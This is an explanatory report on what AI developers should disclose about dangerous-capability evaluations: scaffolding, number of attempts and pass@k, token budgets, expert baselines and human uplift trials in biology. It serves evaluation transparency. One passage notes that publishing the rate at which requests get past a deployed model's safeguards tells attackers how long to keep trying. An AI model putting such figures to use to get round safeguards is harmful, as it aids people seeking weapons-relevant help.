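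Current practice offers some support for openness. SecureBio, an organisation used to handling hazardous biology, says it discloses the frameworks, scaffolds, tools and settings for each evaluation, and the model configurations it could use, unless they contain hazardous information or protected intellectual property. This shows that it considers most setup details publishable, though its view is hardly independent, because two of its staff helped write the standard that McCaslin led.

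### A ladder of description for scaffolding

An evaluator can choose how much detail to give about the setup. The table shows five levels of detail for the magicians' test. Everything in it is invented except Inspect, UK AISI's public evaluation software.

| Level of detail | What the society could publish | What an outsider can judge | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "An agent with tools" | Almost nothing | None |
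| Tool types | "Web search, a video player and a notebook" | Whether an obvious tool is missing | Very low for everyday tools |
| Named framework | "The ReAct agent in Inspect, with standard settings" | The quality of the basic scaffold | Very low, since the framework is already public |
| Development effort | "120 hours over three weeks; 14 versions tried on 20 practice tricks; correct answers rose from 8 to 12 and did not rise in the last week" | How hard the society tried, and whether it was still making progress | Low |
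| Prompts and code | The full text | Nearly everything, including mistakes | Plausible if they contain methods specific to the harmful task |

Outsiders can judge the quality of the setup only if the evaluator at least names the framework. Anyone can then download it, run it with a public model on harmless tasks and see how well it works. A list of tools lets outsiders check only for omissions, since "web search" could mean a good search engine or one that fails half the time.

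Details of the development effort help a reader judge whether a better setup would have been easy to build. The record of progress is more useful than the number of hours, because a skilled team may achieve more in 30 hours than an inexperienced one does in 300. If the score on the practice tricks was still climbing when the society stopped, the final score probably understates the model's ability. If the score had been flat for a week, the society had run out of ideas that worked, although someone else might have a better one.

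Anthropic writes that better prompting and scaffolding somewhat reduce Mythos 5.1's scientific weaknesses, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remain "even with persistent effort". This claim helps support its conclusion that the model can't replace rare experts. Anthropic could have strengthened the claim by reporting the hours spent, the number of setups tried and the improvement from each round. These figures would let readers judge how persistent the effort was without revealing any prompts.

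Misuse becomes plausible once a report includes certain prompts and code. A prompt that divides a dangerous project into the right steps contains part of the expertise an attacker lacks, while a prompt that tells an agent to plan its work and check its answers is equally useful for ordinary tasks such as filing a tax return. Evaluators can publish the general prompts and replace the specialised ones with a description of their purpose and length.

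Tool names occasionally need the same care at a much lower level of the ladder. If a model scores badly with web search and very well with one particular biology program, an attacker who reads the program's name learns what to download. Calling it "a specialised design program" would keep most of the meaning for readers. The evaluator should choose that wording before the test, as with fine-grained scores.

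A developer may also keep harmless scaffolding secret for commercial reasons. It can still report how much effort went into building the scaffolding and how it compares with a public scaffold, and let an outside body examine the code privately. If the developer reports a low score and describes the setup only as "an agent with tools", readers can't tell whether the model or the setup was weak.

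## Describing the number of attempts and the resources allowed

Suppose the magicians' model tries to explain one trick five times. It gives the right explanation twice and the same wrong explanation three times. The model scores 40%, 100% or nothing on that trick, depending on how the society combines the five answers. "Five attempts per task" could describe any of four procedures:

- Repeated runs to measure noise. The society averages the five results and gets 40%. That figure describes a spectator who asks once and accepts whatever comes back.
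- Several attempts of which any success counts. One right explanation is enough, so the model scores 100%. The matching user is persistent and can tell when an attempt has worked, like someone trying a bunch of keys in a lock.
- The best answer, chosen by a grader. Only the chosen answer counts, so the score depends on how well the grader chooses. This resembles a spectator with a friend who knows some magic.
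- A majority vote. The wrong explanation wins by three to two and the model scores nothing. This is the user who cannot check the answers and trusts the most common one.

The AAIMES Network's guide to automated evaluation asks evaluators to document which method they used, because each one measures something different.

Repeated runs are useful even when persistence doesn't matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of an agent's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. A three-point gap between two models that each ran once may therefore be due to chance.

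### Who recognises the success?

If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, someone has to identify the successful attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had an early coding model write 100 programs for each of 164 problems. When they used automatic tests to find a working program, the model solved 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% it solved with a single attempt.

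More attempts can widen the gap between how often a model produces a correct answer and how often that answer is chosen. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small model's share of mathematics problems solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a scoring model chose the answer, the largest improvement over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The small model and the scoring model are both old, and newer models may be better at picking out their own good answers, but a user still has to choose one of the answers.

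Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds suits threat models in which the attacker can easily check each attempt. People can usually tell at once whether software works, but a laboratory protocol may take weeks and scarce materials to test. Ten protocols of which one works could therefore be nearly useless to a beginner, though not to a group with the time and materials to test all ten.

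The phrase "best-of-N" doesn't specify who chooses the best response. For example, McCaslin and colleagues' sample text for developers describes generating five responses per question and keeping the "highest-scoring" one, without saying who scores them. If the test's own graders choose, the result is an any-success score. If a separate AI model chooses without seeing the answer key, the result shows what a user with the same AI model could get.

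Grading errors also add up over repeated attempts. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, like the strict grader in the earlier example, and a model never answers correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that the grader accepts at least one of ten answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the model would appear to solve about 40% of the tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that more attempts cannot separate such false successes from true ones.

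Grading errors often cluster on a few questions, which reduces how much they inflate an any-success score. An evaluator might also let several autograders vote, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns against assuming that a majority of AI judges converges on the truth. A report that gives an any-success score should give the grader's false-acceptance rate beside it.

### How to calculate pass@k

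An evaluator could measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, by trying each task exactly k times and counting the tasks with a success, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains no success, and subtracting from 1 gives the chance that it contains at least one. The test score is the average of this last value over all tasks.

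Suppose the magicians' model explains a trick in 2 of 10 attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@5 directly from the success rate gives estimates that are too low on average. Here, that calculation is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An underestimate is the more dangerous error when claiming that a model lacks an ability.

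### Two tests with the same average

Suppose a model averages 5% on two tests of 100 tasks each, with one attempt per task. On the uniform test, it has a 5% chance of solving each task. On the all-or-nothing test, it always solves the same five tasks and never solves the other 95.

A report that gives only "5%, averaged over ten attempts" could describe two different results. In one, the model has a 5% chance of solving each task on every attempt. It then solves about 40% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and more than 99% in 100 attempts, so a persistent user could eventually get a solution to almost any task. In the other, the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so further attempts give the user nothing new.

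The share of tasks the model solved at least once differs between the two tests. It would be about 40% for the uniform test and 5% for the other. The highest score from any single run, which McCaslin and colleagues suggest reporting alongside the average, can't replace this figure. On the uniform test, the best of ten runs would typically score only 8% or 9%, because each run succeeds on different tasks.

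Real tests fall between the two extremes. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 34.4% on a single attempt. The last two columns show what that average would have implied on each kind of invented test.

| | Measured | If every task had the same chance | If every task were all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on one attempt | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| At least one success in five | 52.9% | 88% | 34.4% |
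| Five successes in five | 15.5% | 0.5% | 34.4% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why scores on mathematics tests often rise slowly as attempts increase. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But the average score rises more slowly because the model has only a tiny chance of solving a few of the problems, and the number of such problems determines how much additional attempts would raise the score.

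An evaluator can therefore help readers most by publishing how many tasks the model never solved, solved once, solved twice, and so on. For ten attempts per task, this means publishing eleven numbers without naming any task. Readers can then use the formula to calculate pass@k for any k up to ten.

Even this doesn't show what would happen with far more attempts. If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 straight failures, that upper limit falls to 3%. "Never solved in ten attempts" is weak evidence of inability if the threat model includes someone who will try a thousand times.

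### Token, time and money limits

An evaluator also has to decide when to stop each attempt. The limit may be in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), steps, hours or dollars. A score at one limit has the same ambiguity as an average over attempts. Two models may both score 30% at two million tokens even though only one of them would score higher with more tokens.

Evaluators testing hacking skill have found that models solve more tasks when allowed more tokens. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), UK AISI and the security company Irregular each ran private tasks with much larger token limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.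 AISI cautions that the samples were too small to give precise success rates.

In June, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) published a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which analysed up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with at least five runs per task. They counted a model's score as having levelled off if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when testing stopped. On 71 hacking puzzles, the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, the older had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest model had already completed most of the steps.

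Results on the other five benchmarks, for six models, were mixed:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain in points | Still rising at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly for newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | For one or two models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | For all six |
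| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | For about half |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | No |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. A model with a flat curve may not have reached its limit, since McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold, and a better one might have made use of the extra tokens. They did not test biological or chemical weapons knowledge. HealthBench may be the closest comparison for a test of written advice, where a model can't check its work by running it, but that is a guess from one benchmark.

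Larger resource limits can change a conclusion about risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the longest hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled human would take. The estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it extrapolates beyond the longest task in the set, which AISI says takes 12 hours. The strongest models of spring 2026 solved nearly all the longest tasks even with the smaller limit, so for them the tasks had become the constraint.

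Newer models generally gained more from large limits than older ones did. A limit that was more than enough for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's, and a test that keeps the same limit could understate how fast the ability is growing.

A token limit is ambiguous unless the report states how the evaluator divided the tokens among attempts. "Fifty million tokens per task" could mean one long attempt or ten attempts of five million. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two arrangements at equal totals. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts solved 60.6% of the questions and one long attempt solved 41.7%. On FrontierMath, the difference averaged less than three percentage points, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt.

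The evaluator should also disclose whether the software told the model if its answers were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25.2 points with this feedback but only 9.3 without it. Even without feedback, the main scores gave credit if any submitted answer was right, including when the model later switched to a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. An attacker who can test each answer is in a similar position to the model with feedback, but one who can't may do worse than either score suggests.

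A limit stated in money is the easiest to compare with a threat model, because it shows what an attacker would have to spend. In the institute's hacking tests, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, so expense is not a good reason to test a leading model at only one small limit. Because prices fall, a report should give the token limit as well as the cost.

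Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the token limit rises, this figure tends to fall because more attempts succeed, then rise again because attempts that will fail anyway use more tokens. The lowest point helps an evaluator choose a limit, but the figure doesn't show how success is spread across tasks. At $10 per attempt, an average success rate of 5% gives a cost per success of $200 on both the uniform test, where each task is solved in 5% of attempts, and the all-or-nothing test, where 5% of tasks are always solved and the rest never are. Someone who wants a particular task solved can expect to pay about $200 on the uniform test, but on the all-or-nothing test will either pay $10 or never succeed at any price.

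### What a short disclosure could contain

The magicians could publish the following. All of it is invented.

The model made ten independent attempts at each of 60 tricks, with the same prompt and a limit of one million tokens per attempt. Nobody told it whether its answers were right. It succeeded in 20% of attempts, explaining 21 tricks (35%) at least once and 5 every time. With half the tokens, it would have succeeded in 17% of attempts. The limit cut off 30% of the failed attempts. An attempt cost $3 on average.

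A reader can now see that repeated attempts help, but much less than if every trick had the same 20% chance, when the model would have explained 89% of them within ten attempts. Doubling the tokens raised the score from 17% to 20%, a rate of about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the score was still rising at the limit. The share of failures that the limit cut off also suggests that more tokens would help, since they would probably have helped less if the model had given up on nearly all of the failures by itself. The society can get the half-limit score from its existing logs by counting the successes that came before that point.

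### Are any of these numbers hazardous?

Attempt counts and resource limits contain almost no operational content. Someone who fails once can think of trying again without reading a model report. The AAIMES Network's list of material to withhold includes neither, and McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish both.

Publishing a success rate per attempt is closer to hazardous. An attacker who reads that a model completes a particular sensitive task in 5% of attempts, at $10 each, can work out that $200 buys 20 attempts and a 64% chance of at least one success. Without that rate, a few early failures might have put them off. The evaluator should leave it out, like any other score for a named sensitive topic.

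Figures for the test as a whole reveal little that still needs protecting. The average success rate per attempt is the score, which the report already gives. The share of tasks solved at least once shows whether repeated attempts help, but an attacker can learn that by trying repeatedly, while an outside reader has no other way to tell the uniform test from the all-or-nothing one. The same reasoning applies to a curve showing that success rises with the budget. It may encourage a well-funded attacker to spend more, but the institute has already published the general pattern, and without the curve a reader could mistake a small budget for a weak model.

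If a report states that one request in 400 got past a deployed model's safeguards, attackers would learn roughly how long to keep trying. The success rate should therefore stay private until the developer has fixed the weakness.

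## Describing the experts and the human comparison

Even a reader who knows how many attempts a model had, and what they cost, can't judge whether a score of 60% is alarming without knowing how people do on the same test. The score could be far above what a trained biologist manages, or below what a student gets with a search engine. Evaluators therefore give the test to people, and they rely on other people to design it. Most of what a reader needs to know about both groups is safe to publish, because it concerns their training and working conditions.

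### What the experts did

Besides grading answers, experts have four main roles in an evaluation, each requiring a different background. The quoted statements in the table are invented.

| Role | What a reader needs to know | What the magicians' society could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Advising on the threat | Whether they know how the people who cause harm behave | "Three theatre managers, each with over ten years of dealing with hecklers" |
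| Writing the tasks | Whether they practise the exact skill in the test, and who pays them | "Four designers of stage illusions, paid by the society, with no ties to the AI company" |
| Probing the model | Whether they know both the subject and how to use AI models, and how long they spent | "Two illusionists with a year's practice in red-teaming, 30 hours each" |
| Taking the test for comparison | Whether they match the level of skill the score will stand for, and how the evaluator found them | "Twelve illusionists from five clubs, paid by the hour with a bonus for high scores" |

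An evaluator can protect the experts' identities by reporting each characteristic separately for the whole group. McCaslin and colleagues do this in their sample text for 15 invented experts, which gives the number in each of four fields, a range of 4 to 28 years of experience, and the number who have worked in high-security laboratories. Listing each person's field, years of experience and past employers together would be riskier, because a colleague might recognise someone. That person could then face harassment, or approaches from people who want their knowledge.

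The sample text also states that 13 of the 15 experts work in the United States and that few have direct experience of weapons development. Disclosing limitations like these creates no safety risk. How the experts were recruited also matters, because experts from a single research group may all know the same techniques and have the same gaps in their knowledge.

A report should also state whether anyone had more than one role. If the people who wrote the tasks also take the test, their scores will be too high and the model will look safer than it is. A developer's employees can be good task writers, but they may have an interest in the result, so a reader needs to know which roles they filled.

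### When "expert" means the wrong specialism

Suppose the magicians' society tests a model on stage illusions and reports that it scored 45%, against 35% for "professional magicians". If nearly all those magicians perform card tricks, the label is accurate but doesn't show that the model beat people working outside their field. Designers of stage illusions might have scored 80%.

The same thing can happen among people with similar doctorates. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, microbiologists average 71.2% on questions close to their own work and 58.3% on questions about a different stage of an attack. A model that scored 65% would be below these experts on the first kind of question and above them on the second.

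Some evaluations need experts from different professions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon and Nemesys Insights in which non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Technical experts judged the science. Operational experts, with backgrounds in areas such as terrorism research, intelligence and law enforcement, judged whether the attacker could carry out the practical side without getting caught, which a good chemist might not be able to assess.

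Gupta and colleagues published the entry requirements for both groups and the number of experts in each field: 12 chemical, 12 biological, 11 radiological, 11 nuclear and 32 operational. Those figures add up to 78, but the paper's conclusion gives a total of 67. The radiological and nuclear experts were probably largely the same people. If all 11 served in both fields, the total would be exactly 67. One more sentence could have explained the difference without revealing anything about any individual.

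### What makes a comparison with people fair

A human baseline is easiest to interpret if people and the model do the same tasks in the same format. The report also has to give the time people had, the tools they could use and their incentives to try hard. McCaslin and colleagues' sample covers all of this in a paragraph. The experts get eight hours, internet access without AI, basic modelling software, $200 an hour and a bonus for high scores. Fourteen of the 15 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

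These conditions are the human equivalent of elicitation. If the society gives its illusionists ten minutes and no books, they might score 30%, but with two hours and a library they might score 55%. A model that scores 45% would look better than the experts in the first case and worse in the second. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a weak baseline can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

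A baseline can also be too strong, which is the more convenient error for a developer that wants to release a model. This can happen if each expert answers only the questions in their own specialism while the model answers all of them, or if the experts have software that the model lacks. Conversely, the comparison favours the model if it gets credit for any success in ten attempts and people get only one attempt.

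Human scores need a measure of uncertainty as well, since few evaluators can afford many experts. In McCaslin and colleagues' examples, the experts score 62% (95% confidence interval 51.7% to 72.3%) and a model scores 47.3% (42.1% to 52.5%). The intervals overlap slightly, so a reader might conclude that the two could be equal. A better check is the interval for the difference. The intervals extend about 10.3 and 5.2 points on either side of the scores, so if the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is

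√(10.3² + 5.2²) ≈ 11.5.

The difference is 14.7 ± 11.5 points, or roughly 3 to 26. The model probably scores below the experts, but perhaps only slightly.

The Frontier Model Forum puts participant profiles and human scores in its public tier, and thinks publishing the scores is unlikely to increase the risk. It lets evaluators keep the profiles vague if the results are sensitive, which makes sense for some findings. For example, a report that first-year students with AI matched specialists on a dangerous task would show attackers how little training they need.

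### The missing baseline for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better on every test, but not whether it had reached a worrying level, because an improvement from poor to mediocre would have looked much the same as one from good to above expert level.

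Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three of the tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Making this comparison did not require a new experiment or the disclosure of anything hazardous. In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to include such scores in the model report, even when they are already published elsewhere, because few readers will look for them.

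However, the correction has a flaw, which Reed and colleagues disclose in a caption. The experts took the virology test in the harder format, which requires every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one, so the comparison favors Gemini.

OpenAI's models scored higher in Gemini's format than in the other, by 15 points for o3 and 24 for o1. If the format made the same difference to people, the experts would have scored roughly 15 to 24 points higher in Gemini's format. That assumption is very uncertain, since people may be better or worse than models at guessing from a list of options. The only reliable way to compare the model with the experts is to give both the same version.

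The flaw affects one of the six tests. Even without that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the experts on at least two tests, so the overall picture is still more worrying than the one in Google DeepMind's report. This imperfect baseline was much more useful than none, mainly because Reed and colleagues stated what was wrong with it.

### Trials with human participants

A controlled trial measures how much a model helps people, so its result depends on who takes part. The Frontier Model Forum would publish participants' profiles but keep the trial's in-depth methods private or share them only within trusted networks. One trial that the Forum helped fund is a good test of whether that caution is necessary.

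Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) fully describe Active Site's laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, such as growing cells and producing a harmless virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and AI models from three companies, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing the study. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

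The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues published far more of the method than the Forum's tiers suggest. The paper describes each task in detail, including the pass mark, and the statistical plan and analysis code are public. This was reasonably safe because the tasks were stand-ins that used harmless materials, and the designers kept them separate so that their products did not add up to something dangerous. An advisory board that included a Forum representative and specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication and approved it.

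The Forum's default therefore looks too strict for trials built on harmless tasks. The board might have been more hesitant if the AI group had done three times as well, but most of the design would have been just as harmless.

The published details also help readers avoid overinterpreting the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the main result, the 95% confidence interval puts the success rate with AI between about a quarter of the rate without it and 2.6 times that rate. Reporting only that "AI access made no significant difference" would have sounded like evidence that the models couldn't help, but the trial was too small to show that.

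More detailed measurements suggested some benefit from AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Even this level of openness left it unclear why the AI group failed. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went through the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, looks at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials before doing the hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several materials, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method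 that could have worked.

Twelve people completed that task. That is 21% of 56, which suggests that beginners' poor manual skill was the main obstacle. It is also 41% of 29, and by that measure bad advice from the models explains more of the failures. The 41% is an upper estimate because some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. The cause of the failures matters because 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, while poor manual skill would be as much of a problem as before.

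### Who counts as a novice

The word "novice" can be as misleading as "expert". In Hong and colleagues' trial, half the participants came from biological subjects and 18% from the humanities or other non-scientific fields. Gupta and colleagues set a maximum level of knowledge for each type of weapon, and a minimum for every type except nuclear. For biology, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but could not have a degree in the field. A reader who compared the two trials without these details could mistake a difference between the participants for a difference between the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting the effect separately for each type of user and level of expertise, since organised groups can pool their skills and may gain more from the same information than one person can.

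Gupta and colleagues' trial also shows where the Forum's caution still applies. The 527 participants' task was to plan attacks, so a good plan would be operational content. The paper gives the entry rules, group sizes, blinding and scoring scales, which are all harmless. It also names the one type of weapon for which the model's help was large enough to count as material. Naming it is an attention hazard, though the paper reports that the developer had added safeguards and that the model no longer crossed the thresholds when retested.

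Readers also need to know where the participants worked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices did biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI beat those without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat the expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one. "Novices with AI outperform experts" would be a fair summary, but it would badly mislead readers who thought it referred to laboratory work. The novices also often scored lower than the models did alone, so they weren't using the models' full capability.

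McCaslin and colleagues' standard doesn't cover trials, but they give preliminary advice in an appendix. They advise evaluators to disclose how much AI training and experience participants had, which models they used, whether safeguards were on, and how the evaluator prevented cheating. Hong and colleagues disclose most of this. All participants had four hours of AI training, and four people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, which did not change the conclusions.

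*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) provides a fuller set of 33 guidelines. One recommendation is to keep the same model version throughout a trial. Active Site instead gave participants new models as companies released them, which is closer to real life but makes it harder to tell which model the result describes. Hong and colleagues give the dates, so readers can see that the newest models arrived only in the last weeks.

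### When people can't take the test

McCaslin and colleagues expect most good reasons for not having a human baseline to be of two kinds. Either the comparison isn't feasible because of cost, law or safety, or it wouldn't be informative, for instance because earlier models already score far above experts. Feasibility is a real problem for weapons-related tests. In one of their invented examples, export controls restrict who can see the questions, and approval would take 6 to 12 months for each technical area. A developer gets full marks only if it supports its reason with details like these, because otherwise readers can't tell whether it tried to arrange a comparison.

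The developer must then offer another point of comparison and explain its weaknesses. A company whose model is behind the leading ones can show that its model scores below a more capable one. This takes little work, but it shows only that the new model adds little to what is already available. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet, in which each model is compared with a slightly better one and the absolute level of danger can rise without any single comparison looking alarming. For example, six releases that each score five points higher than the last add up to a 30-point increase.

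Evaluators can also ask a panel of experts which scores would worry them. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, eight biosecurity experts complete three rounds of a Delphi process, in which members give their judgments, see a summary of the group's views and revise. They agree that scores of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher would be highly concerning. The report can state the members' fields, the number of rounds and the thresholds without revealing any questions.

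A panel's judgment is still a poor substitute for a measurement. Before Active Site's results were known, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) estimated how many participants would complete the core tasks. They expected 12% to succeed without AI and 27% with it, but the actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. They were estimating beginners' success, not setting a danger threshold, but both require judging how test performance translates into practical work.

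An evaluator may be able to get some real human data by giving people harmless stand-in tasks in the same format. If the model scores 70% on the stand-ins and specialists score 50%, readers can roughly compare the two, even though nobody outside the evaluator's team has seen the hazardous questions. The model's score on the hazardous set would show whether it does as well there, but specialists might score differently on that set, so the report should explain how the two sets differ in difficulty.

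## Which omissions most weaken an outside judgment

No developer publishes everything about a test, so readers of a model report have to decide which gaps matter. Without the human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, readers could not see that the model matched or beat experts. Not knowing where the graders went to university would have made almost no difference to their judgment.

### What three detailed reports lacked

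Reed and colleagues found the Gemini gap while checking three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts independently assessed every criterion and recorded their reasons. The three authors then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They sent their judgments to each company's safety team for comment before finalising them.

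Their summary counts 23 criteria. (STREAM has 28, but some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for autograders.) At least one report fully satisfied eight of the 23, and at least one partly satisfied another eight. No report satisfied the other seven.

Those totals are generous because they take the best practice from any test in any report. No single test came close to them. OpenAI's test on laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and its long-form biology questions met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-described test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

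Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill by following a competitor's example. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for it but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

The seven criteria that nobody met are more worrying. They include a sample question, an adequate account of the elicitation, and a statement of what results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues can only guess why these were left out. A sample question might reveal something sensitive or leak into training data, although a single redacted question carries little risk of either. Publishing the elicitation methods might help attackers or competitors. The third omission is harder to explain on safety grounds, because such a statement would consist mostly of numbers.

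This small study covers three reports from one season and only benchmarks on chemistry and biology, so it leaves out red-teaming and trials with human participants. All three authors had helped write the standard they applied, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. The authors accept that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. Because they picked unusually detailed reports, the typical report of the time was probably worse.

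Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on reports from 2026, although Reed and colleagues asked for that. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found a decline in quality.

The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. It summarises the reports on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for a panel of seven experts. According to these summaries, OpenAI gave the number of questions for several biology tests and the size of the expert group for two of them, and Google DeepMind described the changes it made to its model after the final round of tests. The panel grades companies' conduct rather than checking their reports against STREAM, so the index can't show how many of the seven gaps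 remain.

A much larger survey suggests that missing setup details are normal across AI testing. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results on benchmarks of all kinds. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the token limit. For tests of agents, the limits on the run were always missing. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave none. The data come partly from leaderboards and shared databases, so some settings may have been in an original report but not copied over.

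### How to rank the gaps

A reader can rank omissions by how far each missing fact could move the conclusion, in which direction, and whether the fact is available elsewhere. Counting them would give each one equal weight.

Ghosh and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in their data had a score from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%, the gap the researchers treat as a warning sign, in 94 of 181 groups. Some of that disagreement is chance, but it shows how little a reader can assume about a setup that nobody describes.

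Even published facts can be hard to find. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from the sharing site Hugging Face. It found 947 different section names, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 labels.

The invented test of 50 laboratory troubleshooting tasks, with different numbers, illustrates the ranking. The evaluator reports a score of 20% (10 tasks solved) against a rule-out threshold of 50% and concludes that the model lacks the ability. The report contains nothing else about the method.

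A score of 20% is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If it is the average for a single attempt, five attempts per task would solve between 20% and 67% of the tasks. The lower figure applies if the model always solves the same ten tasks, and the higher one if it has a 20% chance on every task (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). But if the evaluator already counted a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeded, the single-attempt score is between 4% and 20%, and the omission doesn't weaken the conclusion.

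Omitting the number of refusals can weaken an outside judgment more. If the model solved 10 of 50 tasks and refused 25, it solved 40% of the tasks it didn't refuse, which is still below the threshold. With 30 refusals that score would be 50%, and with 40 it would be 100%. A reader who doesn't know the number of refusals can't rule out any of these scores.

Suppose next that the graders credited only half of the correct answers and no wrong ones. The true score would then be 40%. For the true score to be 50%, they would have to have credited only two of every five correct answers, and even a brief check against other experts would probably expose grading that bad.

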